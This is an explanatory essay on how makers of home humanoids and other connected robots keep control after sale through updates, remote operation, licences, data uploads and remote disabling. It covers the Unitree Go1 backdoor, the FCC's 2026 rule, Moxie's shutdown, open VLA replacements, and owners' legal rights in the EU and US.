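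The objection is right about the range of goals, movements and refusals available to the robot. Within that range, the running layers still determine what happens in a particular room. The trainer has much more control if it can change the models after the robot is deployed, because it can then respond to what a particular robot has done.

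## What a maker can do through the connection

Helix runs entirely on the robot, but Figure can replace it over the air. Even if a robot can clear tables without a remote server, its maker can send it new models, have a person operate it or shut it down whenever it connects, and so can keep controlling it long after the sale.

| Channel | What it gives the maker | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|
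| Software update | New models, and so different goals, movements and refusals | Occasional |
| Remote operation | Direct control by a person | Constant during a session |
| Account or licence check | A say in whether the software keeps running | Occasional, but on a schedule |
| Data upload | Records of what the robot has seen and done | Occasional |
| Remote disabling | The power to switch off some or all functions | One brief contact, or none if a licence expires |

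Whether an owner can see or refuse any of this depends on the product, and few home humanoids have detailed public terms yet. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reported in October 2026 that 1X was taking pre-orders for its NEO humanoid and Figure was still testing its robots in homes. Sunday planned a beta test of Memo for late 2026. Older products, such as Boston Dynamics' four-legged industrial robot Spot, have more explicit terms.

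### New models by update

An update can change any of the powers described in the previous section. The maker can replace whichever onboard layer has final control over a movement, unless that layer is a fixed circuit. The files are small enough to download over an ordinary home connection. At two bytes per parameter and 100 megabits a second, the first Helix's slow layer would take about 19 minutes and its fast layer about 13 seconds. Figure would probably have to replace both together, because it trained them jointly.

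1X presents updates as part of the product. In *NEO Home Robot*, the launch announcement of 28 October, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised that the robot would gain abilities "with every software update". NEO can receive updates over Wi-Fi or 5G, according to AI News' *1X's NEO Home Robot Launches*. Unplugging the household router doesn't disconnect the robot if its 5G link is active.

1X's launch announcement doesn't mention whether an owner can decline an update. Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement* for robot vacuums allows the company to install updates "without providing any additional notice or receiving any additional consent". Boston Dynamics' *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2024) has a narrower clause, which allows the company to update the cloud version of Orbit, the software customers use to manage their robots, "to address a high-severity bug or vulnerability".

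If the planner runs in the cloud, the maker can change it without installing anything on the robot, so the owner cannot refuse the change or keep the old version.

An owner can tell from a version number that the software has changed, but not how the robot's behaviour has changed. If an update lowered a robot's success rate at loading the dishwasher from 95 to 85 percent, the robot would still complete ten loads in a row about 20 percent of the time, so a household might take weeks to notice.

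### A person at the controls

NEO's owners can schedule a "1X Expert" for any chore the robot doesn't know. The expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November 2026. During the session, the expert chooses the goal and the movement, which the slow and fast layers normally determine.

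Owners have more control over expert sessions than over updates. They schedule each session and admit the expert by voice or phone, and rings of light at the robot's ears change colour while the expert is connected. According to AI News, owners can also end a session at any time. But these protections depend on software that 1X writes and can update. A physical switch that disconnected the robot's radios would give the owner a separate safeguard.

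Accounts of the robot's "no-go zones" differ. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as rooms the robot can't enter under remote control, while according to SMARTmania the robot stays out of them altogether, so it can't clean them either. 1X also promises to blur people in the video, but this doesn't hide other private information, such as letters on a kitchen table.

An owner who refuses remote operation may lose much of the robot's usefulness at first. When The Wall Street Journal spent a day testing NEO in October 2025, a human operator controlled every task, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X has described remote operation as a short-term plan on the way to full autonomy.

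Remote operation is also the channel most vulnerable to a bad connection. SlashGear mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera in December 2025, apparently after its operator disconnected.

Sunday's *Your privacy is protected* states that Memo "does not need to learn through human tele-operation in your home", because people wearing sensor gloves supply the training examples. This removes one reason for an operator to connect, but there may be others, such as technical support.

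### Licences that have to be renewed

The previous section described a server that can stop a robot by not renewing its permission to move. A licence check can work the same way, except that the permission lasts weeks instead of a second. Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service*, which covers software for industrial robots, requires customers to let their equipment contact the company's servers "at least once per month" so that Intrinsic can check that the software is up to date and the customer is complying with the terms. Another version, Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms*, states that services may be suspended or "otherwise cease to operate".

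An owner who blocks the connection to avoid an unwanted update would therefore also let the licence run out.

The public documents for NEO contain no comparable clause. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), last updated on 28 October, limit the robot to "personal, domestic use only" and forbid resale. Customers see the full Terms of Sale only when 1X invites them to buy, and they have 14 days after the invitation to cancel for a full refund. According to SlashGear, a buyer who pays $20,000 needs no subscription. The alternative is $499 a month, which adds up to the purchase price after about 40 months. 1X calls this a subscription "to use the Robot", so customers who stop paying presumably lose the right to use it.

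The robots Figure sells to businesses may have a similar dependence. The Taiwanese news site NOWnews reported in September 2026 that the $89,000 price of a Figure 03 included one year of a cloud subscription. It did not report which functions would stop if the subscription lapsed.

### What the robot sends back

Uploaded data gives the maker material for the next update, though uploading it doesn't directly change the robot. Figure equipped Figure 03 with a 10-gigabit wireless link so that "the entire fleet" could upload terabytes for continuous learning. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to upload at that speed. It would take more than four and a half days over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, so a maker that relied on ordinary broadband would have to select or compress what the robot sends.

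Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026), effective 21 January, allows the company to collect "photos, videos, or recordings of you and/or of your environment" and use them for product development. The policy covers Figure's services in general and has no separate rules for a robot that moves around a bedroom. Americans in some states may be able to request a copy of their data or have Figure delete it.

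1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before NEO's launch, covers the company's website and doesn't mention the robot's cameras or microphones. 1X has made promises about those elsewhere. AI News reports that NEO operates locally by default, doesn't store personal data, and lets owners opt out of sharing. Ynetnews quotes the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, on why it wants the data: "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product."

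In a reader survey described in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 340 people called the idea of a robot learning from data in their home awful and a breach of privacy, 48 were happy with it, and 409 were unsure but still liked the thought of a housekeeping robot. The respondents chose to take part, so the results don't represent the public.

Opting out later may not undo earlier sharing. A company can delete a recording of someone's kitchen, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (version of 11 December 2025) allow the company to use performance and application data from Spot "in perpetuity" to provide support or improve its products.

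### Switching a robot off from afar

The same terms contain the clearest disabling clause. A customer who buys Spot owns the machine but only has a licence for its software. The licence ends at once, and Boston Dynamics "may disable some or all Product functionality", if the customer

- uses the robot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, or as a weapon
- uses it for an illegal or extremely hazardous purpose
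- uses it in an unstructured way in a home or other consumer setting
- bought it with an academic discount and uses it for something else.

The clause applies equally to a fleet of armed robots and to an engineer who takes Spot home for the weekend, though using this power is much harder to justify in the engineer's case. It provides for no warning or appeal and doesn't specify how the company would find out about the use or disable the robot.

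The maker could disable a robot by sending a command, though an offline robot would receive it only after reconnecting. The maker could also let the robot's licence expire, which works even if the robot is offline. Or it could send an update that removes only one function, such as one that blocks the arm but still lets the robot walk to its charger.

Any method the maker uses has to leave the robot in a safe position. Sunday states that a person can cut Memo's power in any state without the robot falling or suddenly dropping its weight. A humanoid would fall if its power were cut, so a remote shutdown should first make it put down its load and sit or lie down.

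### The undisclosed service on the Go1

Owners can't refuse a remote connection they don't know about. In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a remote-access service on the Go1, a robot dog from the Chinese company Unitree. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, calls it an "undocumented backdoor" that could give the manufacturer, or anyone else with the right key, complete remote control of the robot. A more detailed advisory, also titled *CVE-2025-2894*, adds that owners had no way to opt in or out.

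Unitree cancelled the key two days after the researchers reported the problem, according to the advisory. The company had not acted on an earlier warning. heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* reports that a researcher had publicly pointed out the flaw in December 2023, more than a year before.

Unitree acknowledged a security vulnerability and blamed hackers who had "illegally obtained the management key" to an outside company's service, according to a statement reproduced in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that Unitree shut the service down, said its newer robot dogs and humanoids were unaffected, and called such services a "common feature among many robots on the market". American congressman John Moolenaar called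 the backdoor intentional.

Unitree has explained how strangers could get in, but not why owners had never heard of the service. The published findings show that Unitree could control customers' robots without telling them, but they don't establish that it used this access to spy on anyone. A forgotten support tool would have looked much the same from outside.

Researchers have since found other flaws that gave them full control of newer Unitree robots, the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids (The Hacker News, *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks*, 2026). An attack could spread to nearby robots over Bluetooth, so keeping a robot off the internet would not have been enough to protect it.

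### The American restrictions of July 2026

Concern about remote access led the United States to restrict foreign-made robots. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the country, added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get authorisation. The FCC's official notice, *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), quotes a finding by a group of government agencies that hostile actors could use such robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". The finding required the FCC to list the robots, which it could not have done on its own initiative.

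The FCC's definition of advanced robotic devices covers more than humanoids and robot dogs. It includes robots that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) including any dock, sense their surroundings, and can connect to a network at 200 kilobits a second or more (Mondaq, *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*). Robot vacuums and lawn mowers can qualify, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, cars, drones and medical devices. The controlling software may run "either locally or remotely", so a manufacturer can't avoid the rule by moving its models onboard.

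A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 percent of its component costs. That threshold rises to 75 percent in 2029.

The exemptions are broad for robots already on the market. The FCC (2026) confirmed in its fact sheet that people can keep using robots they own, shops can keep importing and selling models the agency has already authorised, and federal agencies can still buy and use any model. The Department of War can also approve a particular robot or class of robots. Manufacturers have until 1 January 2028 to apply, according to The Hacker News.

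The FCC also made an exception that lets makers of authorised robots send software updates until at least 1 January 2029, if the updates "patch vulnerabilities" or keep the robots compatible with other systems. Paganini (2026), in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, stresses this exception because without it a security measure could have left known flaws unpatched. It is less clear whether new model weights that teach a robot a task such as folding towels would qualify for the exception, or need it at all.

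American robotics companies are divided over the rule. Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports that founders told Rest of World the 65 percent threshold was nearly impossible to meet because American motors and sensors were too expensive, too slow to arrive or unavailable. Some employees had reportedly flown parts from China in their luggage to keep prototypes working. Michael Perry of Persona AI said the government needed to "provide the carrot as well as the stick". But Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics welcomed the rule as protection from cheaper Chinese competitors.

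The government's finding cites the Go1 service, the later Unitree flaws and a case in which someone could access cameras and microphones in thousands of household robots. All three concern who can reach a robot after the sale, but the rule depends on where the robot and its parts come from. The FCC states that it applies "by place of production, not by entity". The entry would therefore not cover robots that a Chinese-owned company built in Ohio with enough American parts, even if the company kept a remote-access key, but it would cover a robot that an American company assembled from Chinese motors, even if the robot had no remote access. The rule leaves the five channels unchanged, though it may still reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, its other stated purpose.

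### Should makers have these powers?

The case for remote powers is strongest when a fault affects many robots. Suppose 10,000 robots each work four hours a day, and a bad update makes them injure someone once every 100,000 hours of combined work. That is one injury every two and a half days. If owners kept using the robots for three months before they heard about a recall, about 36 people would be hurt. A maker that could stop the fleet on the day it found the cause would prevent most of those injuries.

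Testing the update on a few robots first wouldn't be enough. At the same injury rate, a trial group of 100 robots would go 250 days on average before the first injury. A small trial can catch a fault that makes robots drop one plate in ten, but rare and serious faults often appear only after the whole fleet has the new software. Security flaws strengthen the argument, because an owner who ignores updates leaves a robot open to attack by anyone who has read about the flaw.

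The argument against giving makers this access also rests on how many robots it reaches. A stolen key or a faulty update can affect all 10,000 robots at once, whereas an intruder without remote access has to get near each one. The maker's interests can also differ from the owner's. A company might use an update to move a free function into a paid subscription, or disable a robot after a dispute that the company itself decides.

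Makers could keep most of the safety benefit with much narrower powers. They could stop a dangerous fleet if each robot accepted just one remote command, to put down what it is holding and park. Someone who stole the key for that command could still harm a person who relies on the robot to get out of bed, but could not look through its cameras or control its arms. Makers could also wait for the owner's approval before installing updates, and park robots only when an update fixes a fault dangerous enough to justify a recall.

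None of these arguments supports keeping a channel secret. Unitree could have told Go1 owners about the remote-access service and let them turn it off, and still have been able to help any customer who asked.

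## What an owner keeps without the maker's servers

A robot can lose access to its maker's servers for a few hours or permanently. After an outage, the service comes back without the owner doing anything. A customer who cancels a subscription can usually start paying again, and an owner who blocks the connection can unblock it. Bankruptcy is the worst case, because the people who could repair the robot lose their jobs at about the same time as the servers shut down.

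### Seven functions in three designs

The table shows what an owner keeps once the robot has got through the first minutes safely. It assumes the onboard software still runs, which it may not if its licence expires. "Documented" entries are based on a developer's statements or tests, and "inferred" entries follow from how the design works. No entry is based on a trial in which a robot stayed offline for weeks.

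| Function | Both layers onboard (Helix) | Cloud planner, local VLA (ER 2 with On-Device 2) | Whole policy on a server (π0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving and balancing | Kept. Documented: Figure says Helix runs onboard | Kept. Documented for the VLA's movements, inferred for balance | Reduced. Inferred: an onboard controller may hold a pose or balance, but no model chooses movements |
| Known tasks | Kept. Inferred from the onboard placement | Kept for single steps. Documented: the VLA works offline | Lost. Inferred, unless the robot has a small local model |
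| New spoken instructions | Kept if speech recognition runs onboard, otherwise lost. Figure doesn't state which | Reduced. Inferred: the VLA accepts text, but another program has to turn speech into text | Lost. Inferred |
| Multi-step jobs | Kept. Inferred | Reduced. Documented: version 1.5 made about half as much progress on long tasks without its planner | Lost. Inferred |
| Learning new skills | Lost. Documented: Figure trains its models in data centres | Lost. Documented for the first On-Device: tuning went through Google's service | Lost. Inferred |
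| Safety judgement | Kept, as far as the slow layer has any. Figure documents no refusals | Lost without a local substitute. Documented: the reasoning model does this job | Lost. Inferred, but the robot can't carry out a harmful order either |
| Repair | Kept in an outage; reduced or lost if the maker closes. Inferred | The same | The same |

The robot in the middle column needs the most care over a long period, because the household can keep giving it orders after it loses its planner's safety judgement.

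Repair hardly depends on where the models run. *Figure AI Trains Retired Robots to Dive Into Molten Steel* (McKay, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Figure had retired its Figure 02 robots because it could no longer maintain them, and had melted them down to protect its custom actuators (the motor units in the joints) and other designs. If the company that designed the robot couldn't keep it going, an outside workshop without drawings or parts would have little chance. Sony stopped repairing its early AIBO robot dogs even though they didn't need a server and the company was still in business. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes the mourning ceremonies that followed in Japan.

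The battery is likely to be an early problem. Lithium-ion cells typically fall to about 80 percent of their capacity after 500 to 1,000 full charges. A humanoid that uses one charge a day reaches that point in 1.4 to 2.7 years, and if it originally ran for five hours per charge, it then runs for four. The model weights don't wear out, so a robot with everything onboard may still have working software when its owner can no longer get replacement batteries.

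### Moxie's local server

Moxie is a well-documented case of a home robot whose owners lost access to the maker's servers. The American company Embodied released the small robot, which had a screen for a face, in 2020 to help children practise social and emotional skills, and later sold it for about $800. Its main function was conversation, and the language models it used ran in the cloud. In that respect it resembled a robot whose whole policy runs on a server. Moxie couldn't do chores, so its case doesn't show whether a robot could do them offline.

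Embodied said that 90 percent of the processing took place on the robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Meet Moxie, a Social Robot That Helps Kids With Social-Emotional Learning*. A figure like this is a poor guide to what an owner keeps, because the onboard processing can depend on the small share done elsewhere.

In December 2024, Embodied told customers that it was closing and that all Moxie robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). A lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. Embodied wrote in its *Closing FAQs* that the cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". Repairs, warranties and the parent app would end too. The company would give no refunds, except possibly for purchases in the previous 30 days if someone bought the company or its assets. Families who had financed the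 robot through a lender had to contact the lender about the remaining payments. The terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service at any time without notice, and the company described its announcement as a courtesy.

Some children had become very attached to the robot. Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026), which introduces a report by Sara Harrison in MIT Technology Review, quotes a parent who hoped for "a couple days to say goodbye".

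Later that month Embodied announced a plan to keep the robots working, according to AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort*. Justin Beghtol, the company's technical director, wrote OpenMoxie, a program that runs on a computer in the home and handles the messages Moxie used to exchange with Embodied's servers. The robot needed a final update, version 24.10.803, to connect to OpenMoxie. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned owners to install the update before the servers closed, no later than 30 January 2025. Owners who had put the robot in a cupboard after the December announcement could easily have missed the update. The company offered no support or warranty and referred questions to a Reddit forum.

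Owners who managed the installation recovered only some of the robot's features. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's code and instructions, lists daily missions, reading and a workout among the activities that work. Ocean Explorer, Animal Faces and Story Maker are missing, and there is no parent app. Parents gained some new control, since they can set the schedule, remove activities their child dislikes and write their own simple conversations.

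OpenMoxie still depends partly on the cloud. The hub can run on a computer as small as a Raspberry Pi 5, but the standard set-up also needs a paid OpenAI account to recognise speech and generate replies. Embodied's FAQ was therefore wrong about the messaging service but right, for most families, about conversation. If the internet connection fails or OpenAI withdraws the models, the robot can't hold a normal conversation. The code is open, so a programmer could substitute speech and language models that run at home, but a parent who can't program would probably need help.

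It is unclear how many owners succeeded. In *Rip Moxie*, Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) analysed the company's messages and users' online reactions, and found that parents had to handle the technical work and also explain the shutdown to their children.

In 2025 a new company, Moxie Robots, Inc., bought the rights to Moxie and began reactivating existing robots for $39 a month or $348 a year. At the yearly rate, a family would pay the robot's original price again in about 2.3 years. The new company had not received the children's earlier conversations, so a reactivated Moxie had no record of them. The company estimated that 5 percent of robots had missed a 2022 update and couldn't connect without technical work. It had no replacements for worn-out batteries and suggested keeping the robot plugged in or attaching a power bank.

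According to a news summary by Inc. Russia, that company has since announced that it is closing too, and has told users to delete their data and move to OpenMoxie. Moxie's owners therefore depend on the volunteer project again. This suggests that a buyer for a bankrupt maker may only postpone the loss, whereas a program that owners can copy remains available after both companies have closed.

Jibo, an earlier social robot, had a similar end in 2019. In a recorded message quoted in *Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020), it told owners that "the servers out there that let me do what I do" would soon be off. One owner in Texas, who had found the robot annoying, told TRT World for *When a robot dies, are you sad?* that the news broke her heart. Anki, which made the toy robots Cozmo and Vector, also failed, despite reportedly having raised more than $180 million, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Anki,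 Jibo, and Kuri*.

When iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, its customers had better prospects than Moxie's. Liebergall (2025) reported in *Roomba bites the dust* that Roomba vacuums should keep working and that iRobot's main manufacturer and lender would take over the company. A Roomba can also clean without the internet when someone presses the button on top. Moxie had no buyer already in place and no useful function that worked without the server.

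### Replacing the maker's models

An owner can also try to replace the lost models. Several developers have published the weights of their VLAs, so anyone can download a copy and run it without the developer's servers, even if the developer closes. These models include Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5, and SmolVLA from the AI company Hugging Face. On-Device 2 would suit an offline robot too, but Google DeepMind offers it only to trusted testers.

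The memory these models need is modest. At two bytes per parameter, it works out as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | 0.9 GB |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 billion | 6.2 GB |
| π0.5 | About 3.3 billion | 6.6 GB |

A running model also needs memory for images and intermediate results. In its instructions, Physical Intelligence specifies a graphics card with more than 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have.

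Running the model quickly is harder on the robot itself. Cao and colleagues cite measurements in which π0.5, without special optimisation, took 76 milliseconds per run on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, and 458 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor. At that speed, the Thor would miss the 400-millisecond deadline from the earlier tape job, although better-optimised versions met it easily. The RTX 4090 would meet it even with 25 milliseconds of Wi-Fi delay, and would be busy about a fifth of the time.

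The card's maximum power is 450 watts, compared with 130 for the Thor, so it belongs in a computer on wall power. At those maximum ratings, it would still use less energy per run, about 34 joules compared with 60, because it finishes much sooner.

One such card could also run a replacement for the cloud planner. Of its 24 gigabytes of memory, π0.5 takes 6.6, and an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters takes 8 at one byte per parameter. That leaves about 9 gigabytes for speech recognition and working memory. The planner and the VLA would share the processor, so the home server would have to prioritize the VLA while the arm is moving. A planner of this size would probably make more mistakes than Google DeepMind's, but the owner could read and correct its instructions because they would be in words.

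A household could therefore run a complete set of open models on one good gaming computer. Getting them to do the household's chores is much harder, because a downloaded VLA hasn't been trained on that robot or those chores. Chen and colleagues used two hours of demonstrations per task to fine-tune π0.5 for the G1 humanoid. At that rate, ten chores would take 20 hours of recording, and judging by their results, the robot might still fail about half the time or more. The owner would also need a way to control the robot remotely to record the demonstrations, and the maker's remote-control system may have stopped working when its servers shut down.

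An owner can train the model at home by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. According to Physical Intelligence's instructions, this takes more than 22.5 gigabytes of memory, just within the capacity of the RTX 4090. Adjusting the whole model takes more than 70, so most owners would have to rent a data-centre processor for a few hours and copy the finished weights home, after which the robot would not depend on the rented processor.

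Cao and colleagues' tiny local models are a cheaper option for a few fixed chores. An owner could train them on the larger model's successful attempts while the server is still running. But in the tests so far, the server always supplied at least the first chunk of actions in each task.

None of this helps unless the robot has a documented interface through which the owner's software can send it the VLA's targets. Companies that sell robots to researchers provide one. The SO-101 arms used in several of the experiments above have open designs. Unitree allows programming on the education version of the G1, but not on the basic one. Fauna Robotics sells its small humanoid, Sprout, as a platform for developers for $50,000, according to The Independent's *Not ready for robots in homes?*.

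The most useful interface for a humanoid accepts targets for the arms and a walking direction, and leaves the maker's onboard controller to keep the robot upright. Chen and colleagues controlled the G1 this way. An owner with direct control of every leg motor would have to write or train a balance controller, and would probably drop the robot many times. A maker could publish the higher-level interface without revealing how its balance controller works.

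Open-source robot software may still depend on its maker's servers. OpenMind's *OM1*, an open-source program for controlling robots, turns camera images into captions and uses a language model to choose the robot's movements and speech. Its getting-started instructions include obtaining a key for OpenMind's online service. An owner who plans to go offline needs to check which online services the program contacts, as well as whether its code is public.

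### Rights in Europe

*I don't Want You to Die* (2025), a study of who is responsible when a child's robot shuts down, describes gaps in how outdated laws cover companion robots. Europe has since closed some of these gaps, mainly those involving data and security.

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers connected products that collect data about their use or surroundings, a definition that fits a home robot. Owners can obtain the data the maker readily holds, free of charge, and have it sent to someone else, such as a repair shop. Products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also make the data directly accessible to the user where relevant and technically feasible. Direct access is more useful in a bankruptcy because the owner can still read fault codes and joint positions from the robot, while a company that has switched off its servers may not answer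 a request.

These records could help an owner train a replacement model, because a VLA learns from joint positions paired with camera images. Owners' right to the video is less certain, since the act treats some recorded content differently from sensor data. The act also excludes information that the maker has derived from the data with its own complex algorithms, so owners can't use it to demand the trained weights. The smallest manufacturers, which may include robotics start-ups, are largely exempt.

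The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, except for products such as cars and medical devices that have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws to the authorities. The main duties start on 11 December 2027 and generally apply only to products placed on the market from that date.

From that date, a maker will have to fix security flaws for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and tell buyers when support ends. Security updates will have to be free and, where technically feasible, separate from updates that change functions, so an owner could install a fix for the Wi-Fi driver without changing how the robot loads the dishwasher. Under the act, a cloud service is part of the product if the maker designed it and the product needs it for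 one of its functions, so the security duties would also cover a cloud planner.

A duty to fix flaws doesn't require a maker to keep the planner running. A maker could apparently end the cloud service after three years and keep securing the software that remains. If the maker closes, the act requires it to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. Embodied warned its users, but their robots still stopped working.

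EU sales law gives owners a better claim to the function itself. If a product with built-in digital services doesn't work as the contract promised, the seller is liable for at least two years, or longer if the contract promises the service for longer. Because the claim is against the seller, someone who bought a robot from a large shop may get money back even after the maker goes bankrupt, while someone who bought from the maker has to claim alongside its other creditors.

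The EU's repair directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, requires manufacturers to repair certain products at a reasonable price even after the guarantee ends. The list of products includes washing machines, dishwashers and phones, but not humanoids. The directive also extends the seller's liability by a year if the customer chooses a repair under the guarantee, and this rule does benefit robot owners.

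From 18 February 2027, EU rules will generally require that users be able to replace portable batteries in products sold there, and that makers supply spares for at least five years after selling the last unit. This would have helped Moxie's owners but probably won't help owners of humanoids, because a portable battery can weigh at most 5 kilograms. At 200 watt-hours per kilogram, Figure 02's 2.25 kilowatt-hour pack would weigh about 11 kilograms.

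### Rights in the United States

The United States has no general federal rule on how long a maker must support a connected product. In November 2024, Federal Trade Commission staff checked the web pages of 184 such products and found that 163 of the pages, or 89 percent, didn't disclose how long the product would get software updates. The staff warned that failing to disclose this could break the law on written warranties, and that makers could also be deceiving customers if they implied that a product would stay usable longer than it did.

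In 2016 the agency's staff investigated Nest, then a sister company of Google, for switching off the Revolv home hub. They closed the case without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and offered full refunds. An investigation would be less useful against a company like Embodied, which had no money for refunds.

State repair laws give owners more, but their definitions were not written for humanoids. California's law requires makers of electronics and appliances that cost at least $100 wholesale to provide parts, tools and repair information for seven years after they last made the model. It doesn't name robots, though a home robot could plausibly count as an appliance. New York's repair law excludes home appliances, so a robot classed as one would not be covered there. Neither law requires a company to keep a server running or hand over its AI models, and a right to buy parts from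 a bankrupt company is little use unless someone else makes them.

Copyright law can also limit what owners do, because it generally forbids breaking software locks. An exemption that runs until October 2027 lets owners break them to repair consumer devices. It defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications. Reconnecting a robot's original software to a home server might qualify, but installing a different VLA looks more like a modification.

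Contracts could fill some of these gaps before a company fails. *What Happens When Robots Die?* (Aaron, 2025) proposes minimum support periods, published interfaces and software escrow, in which a third party holds the code and releases it to customers if the maker closes. With escrow, Moxie's owners would not have had to wait for former engineers to write a substitute. For a robot foundation model, the deposit would have to include the code, the weights and the balance controller, and customers would still need a computer able to run them. π0.7 runs on a data-centre processor that few households would buy. A group of owners could share one, but they would then depend on whoever ran it.

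### The case for and against disconnecting

An owner who disconnects a working robot stops the maker from changing its behaviour, operating it remotely or collecting recordings of the home. Disconnection also keeps out strangers who break into the maker's systems. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (October 2026) reported that a researcher could access 13 million conversations and that the whole active fleet was open to remote takeover. A disconnected robot would not have been exposed to new intrusions by that route, but any conversations it had already uploaded would still have been exposed.

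Parents could withdraw consent for Embodied to collect their child's data, but this made Moxie inoperable, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*. Parents who exercised this legal right lost the use of an $800 robot.

A disconnected robot also stops receiving software fixes. Embodied's *Recent Moxie Software Releases* lists a January 2024 update that improved battery monitoring, which an owner would want in any device with a lithium battery in a child's bedroom. The maker also can no longer stop a faulty robot. The fault in the earlier recall example would give a single owner about a 1.5 percent risk of injury each year, and the owner would probably notice nothing wrong until the injury happened. The maker can detect such a fault from the fleet's records, but an offline robot doesn't add to those records or receive the command to park.

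An owner who disconnects the robot avoids faults introduced by later updates but keeps any that were already in the software. Freezing a version that has worked safely in thousands of homes for a year is therefore probably safer than freezing the version the robot shipped with, at least until someone finds a flaw in it.

An owner can get most of the privacy and still receive some fixes. A router can block the robot from the internet while leaving it connected to a home server, and the owner can lift the block to install an update after other people have tried it. Recall notices can come by email, and the owner can then switch the robot off by hand. Relying on a manual switch works less well for someone who is away from home when the notice arrives or who can't easily reach the switch.

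An owner can test how the robot works without the maker's servers while the maker is still in business and the robot is under guarantee. The owner should block the robot at the router, disable any mobile connection, and have it do the household's usual chores, including responding to a spoken request to stop. A weekend is long enough to find out whether speech recognition and planning need a server, but the trial should last at least five weeks to catch a licence check that runs once a month.
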